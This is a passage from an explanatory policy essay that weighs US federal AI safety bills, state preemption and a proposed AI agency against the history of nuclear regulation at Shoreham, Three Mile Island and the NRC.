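The July bill would prevent states from imposing new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal law.

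In November, Trahan began rewriting this section. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. The bill will expire in January, so she would have to reintroduce it in a House with a large Democratic majority.

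New York could not regulate Shoreham's radiation hazards, so it used evacuation planning and electricity prices. States would have similar indirect powers under the July bill. AI data centres need land, water and electricity, and state and local officials influence all three. But LILCO could not move a finished reactor, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another state and still sell its model in New York.

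A state with direct power over AI safety could have much wider effects than New York had in the Shoreham dispute. Developers usually offer nearly the same model across the country, so if federal law set only a minimum standard, California's stricter rules could in practice apply to the models Texans use. This is the best argument for a single national rule. The argument is weaker while that rule is untested, because a federal mistake would apply everywhere and no state could correct it.

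The floor also gives states less reason to pursue AI safety through disputes over water or power lines, because they can regulate it openly. At Shoreham, New York pursued nuclear safety through a dispute over traffic. Congress used a limited floor in 1980, when it let states set stricter population limits around new reactors.

### Would an AI agency stop the industry?

Representative Ro Khanna wants an independent federal agency for AI, modeled partly on nuclear regulation. Opponents reply that the NRC kept the country from building reactors. They can point to the long reviews of the 1970s and the costly changes to half-built plants after Three Mile Island. Both parties accepted part of this criticism when Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024.

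But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC licensed 14 new large reactors, and utilities finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and far over budget. They abandoned two others in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion. Construction problems, cheap natural gas and weak demand did more than the NRC to stop the rest.

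Delay would still be a more serious problem for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor can run for 60 years or more, so an 18-month review takes up a small part of its life. Many AI models would no longer be at the frontier by the end of a review that long. An AI agency could avoid some of this delay by licensing the developer and its test facilities, and requiring separate approval only for models with especially dangerous abilities. Licensing would also cover accidents during testing, which approval before release would miss.

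The better reason to copy the NRC is its independence. The FRONTIER Act would put the new office in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, and would have the Secretary appoint the office's head. The AEC had a similar conflict because it promoted the reactors it licensed. An independent commission might resist pressure better, though Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 showed that this protection is limited.

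### Do early rules prevent a backlash?

More than 20 years of federal licensing before Three Mile Island did not stop a majority of Americans from turning against new nuclear plants after the accident. This casts doubt on an argument supporters of early regulation often make, that it would protect AI companies from public anger after an accident. Opposition to nuclear power had grown while the AEC was both promoting and licensing reactors, so some of the rules may even have added to the distrust.

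Early rules can prevent a backlash if they prevent the accident. A rule requiring someone to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse might well have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The improvements after 1979 made plants safer but did not quickly restore public support.

Some of the backlash against AI has already begun. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Their worries went beyond accidents, and data centres were an issue in many races. Rules on testing and incident reports would do little for voters who object to a data centre near their homes.
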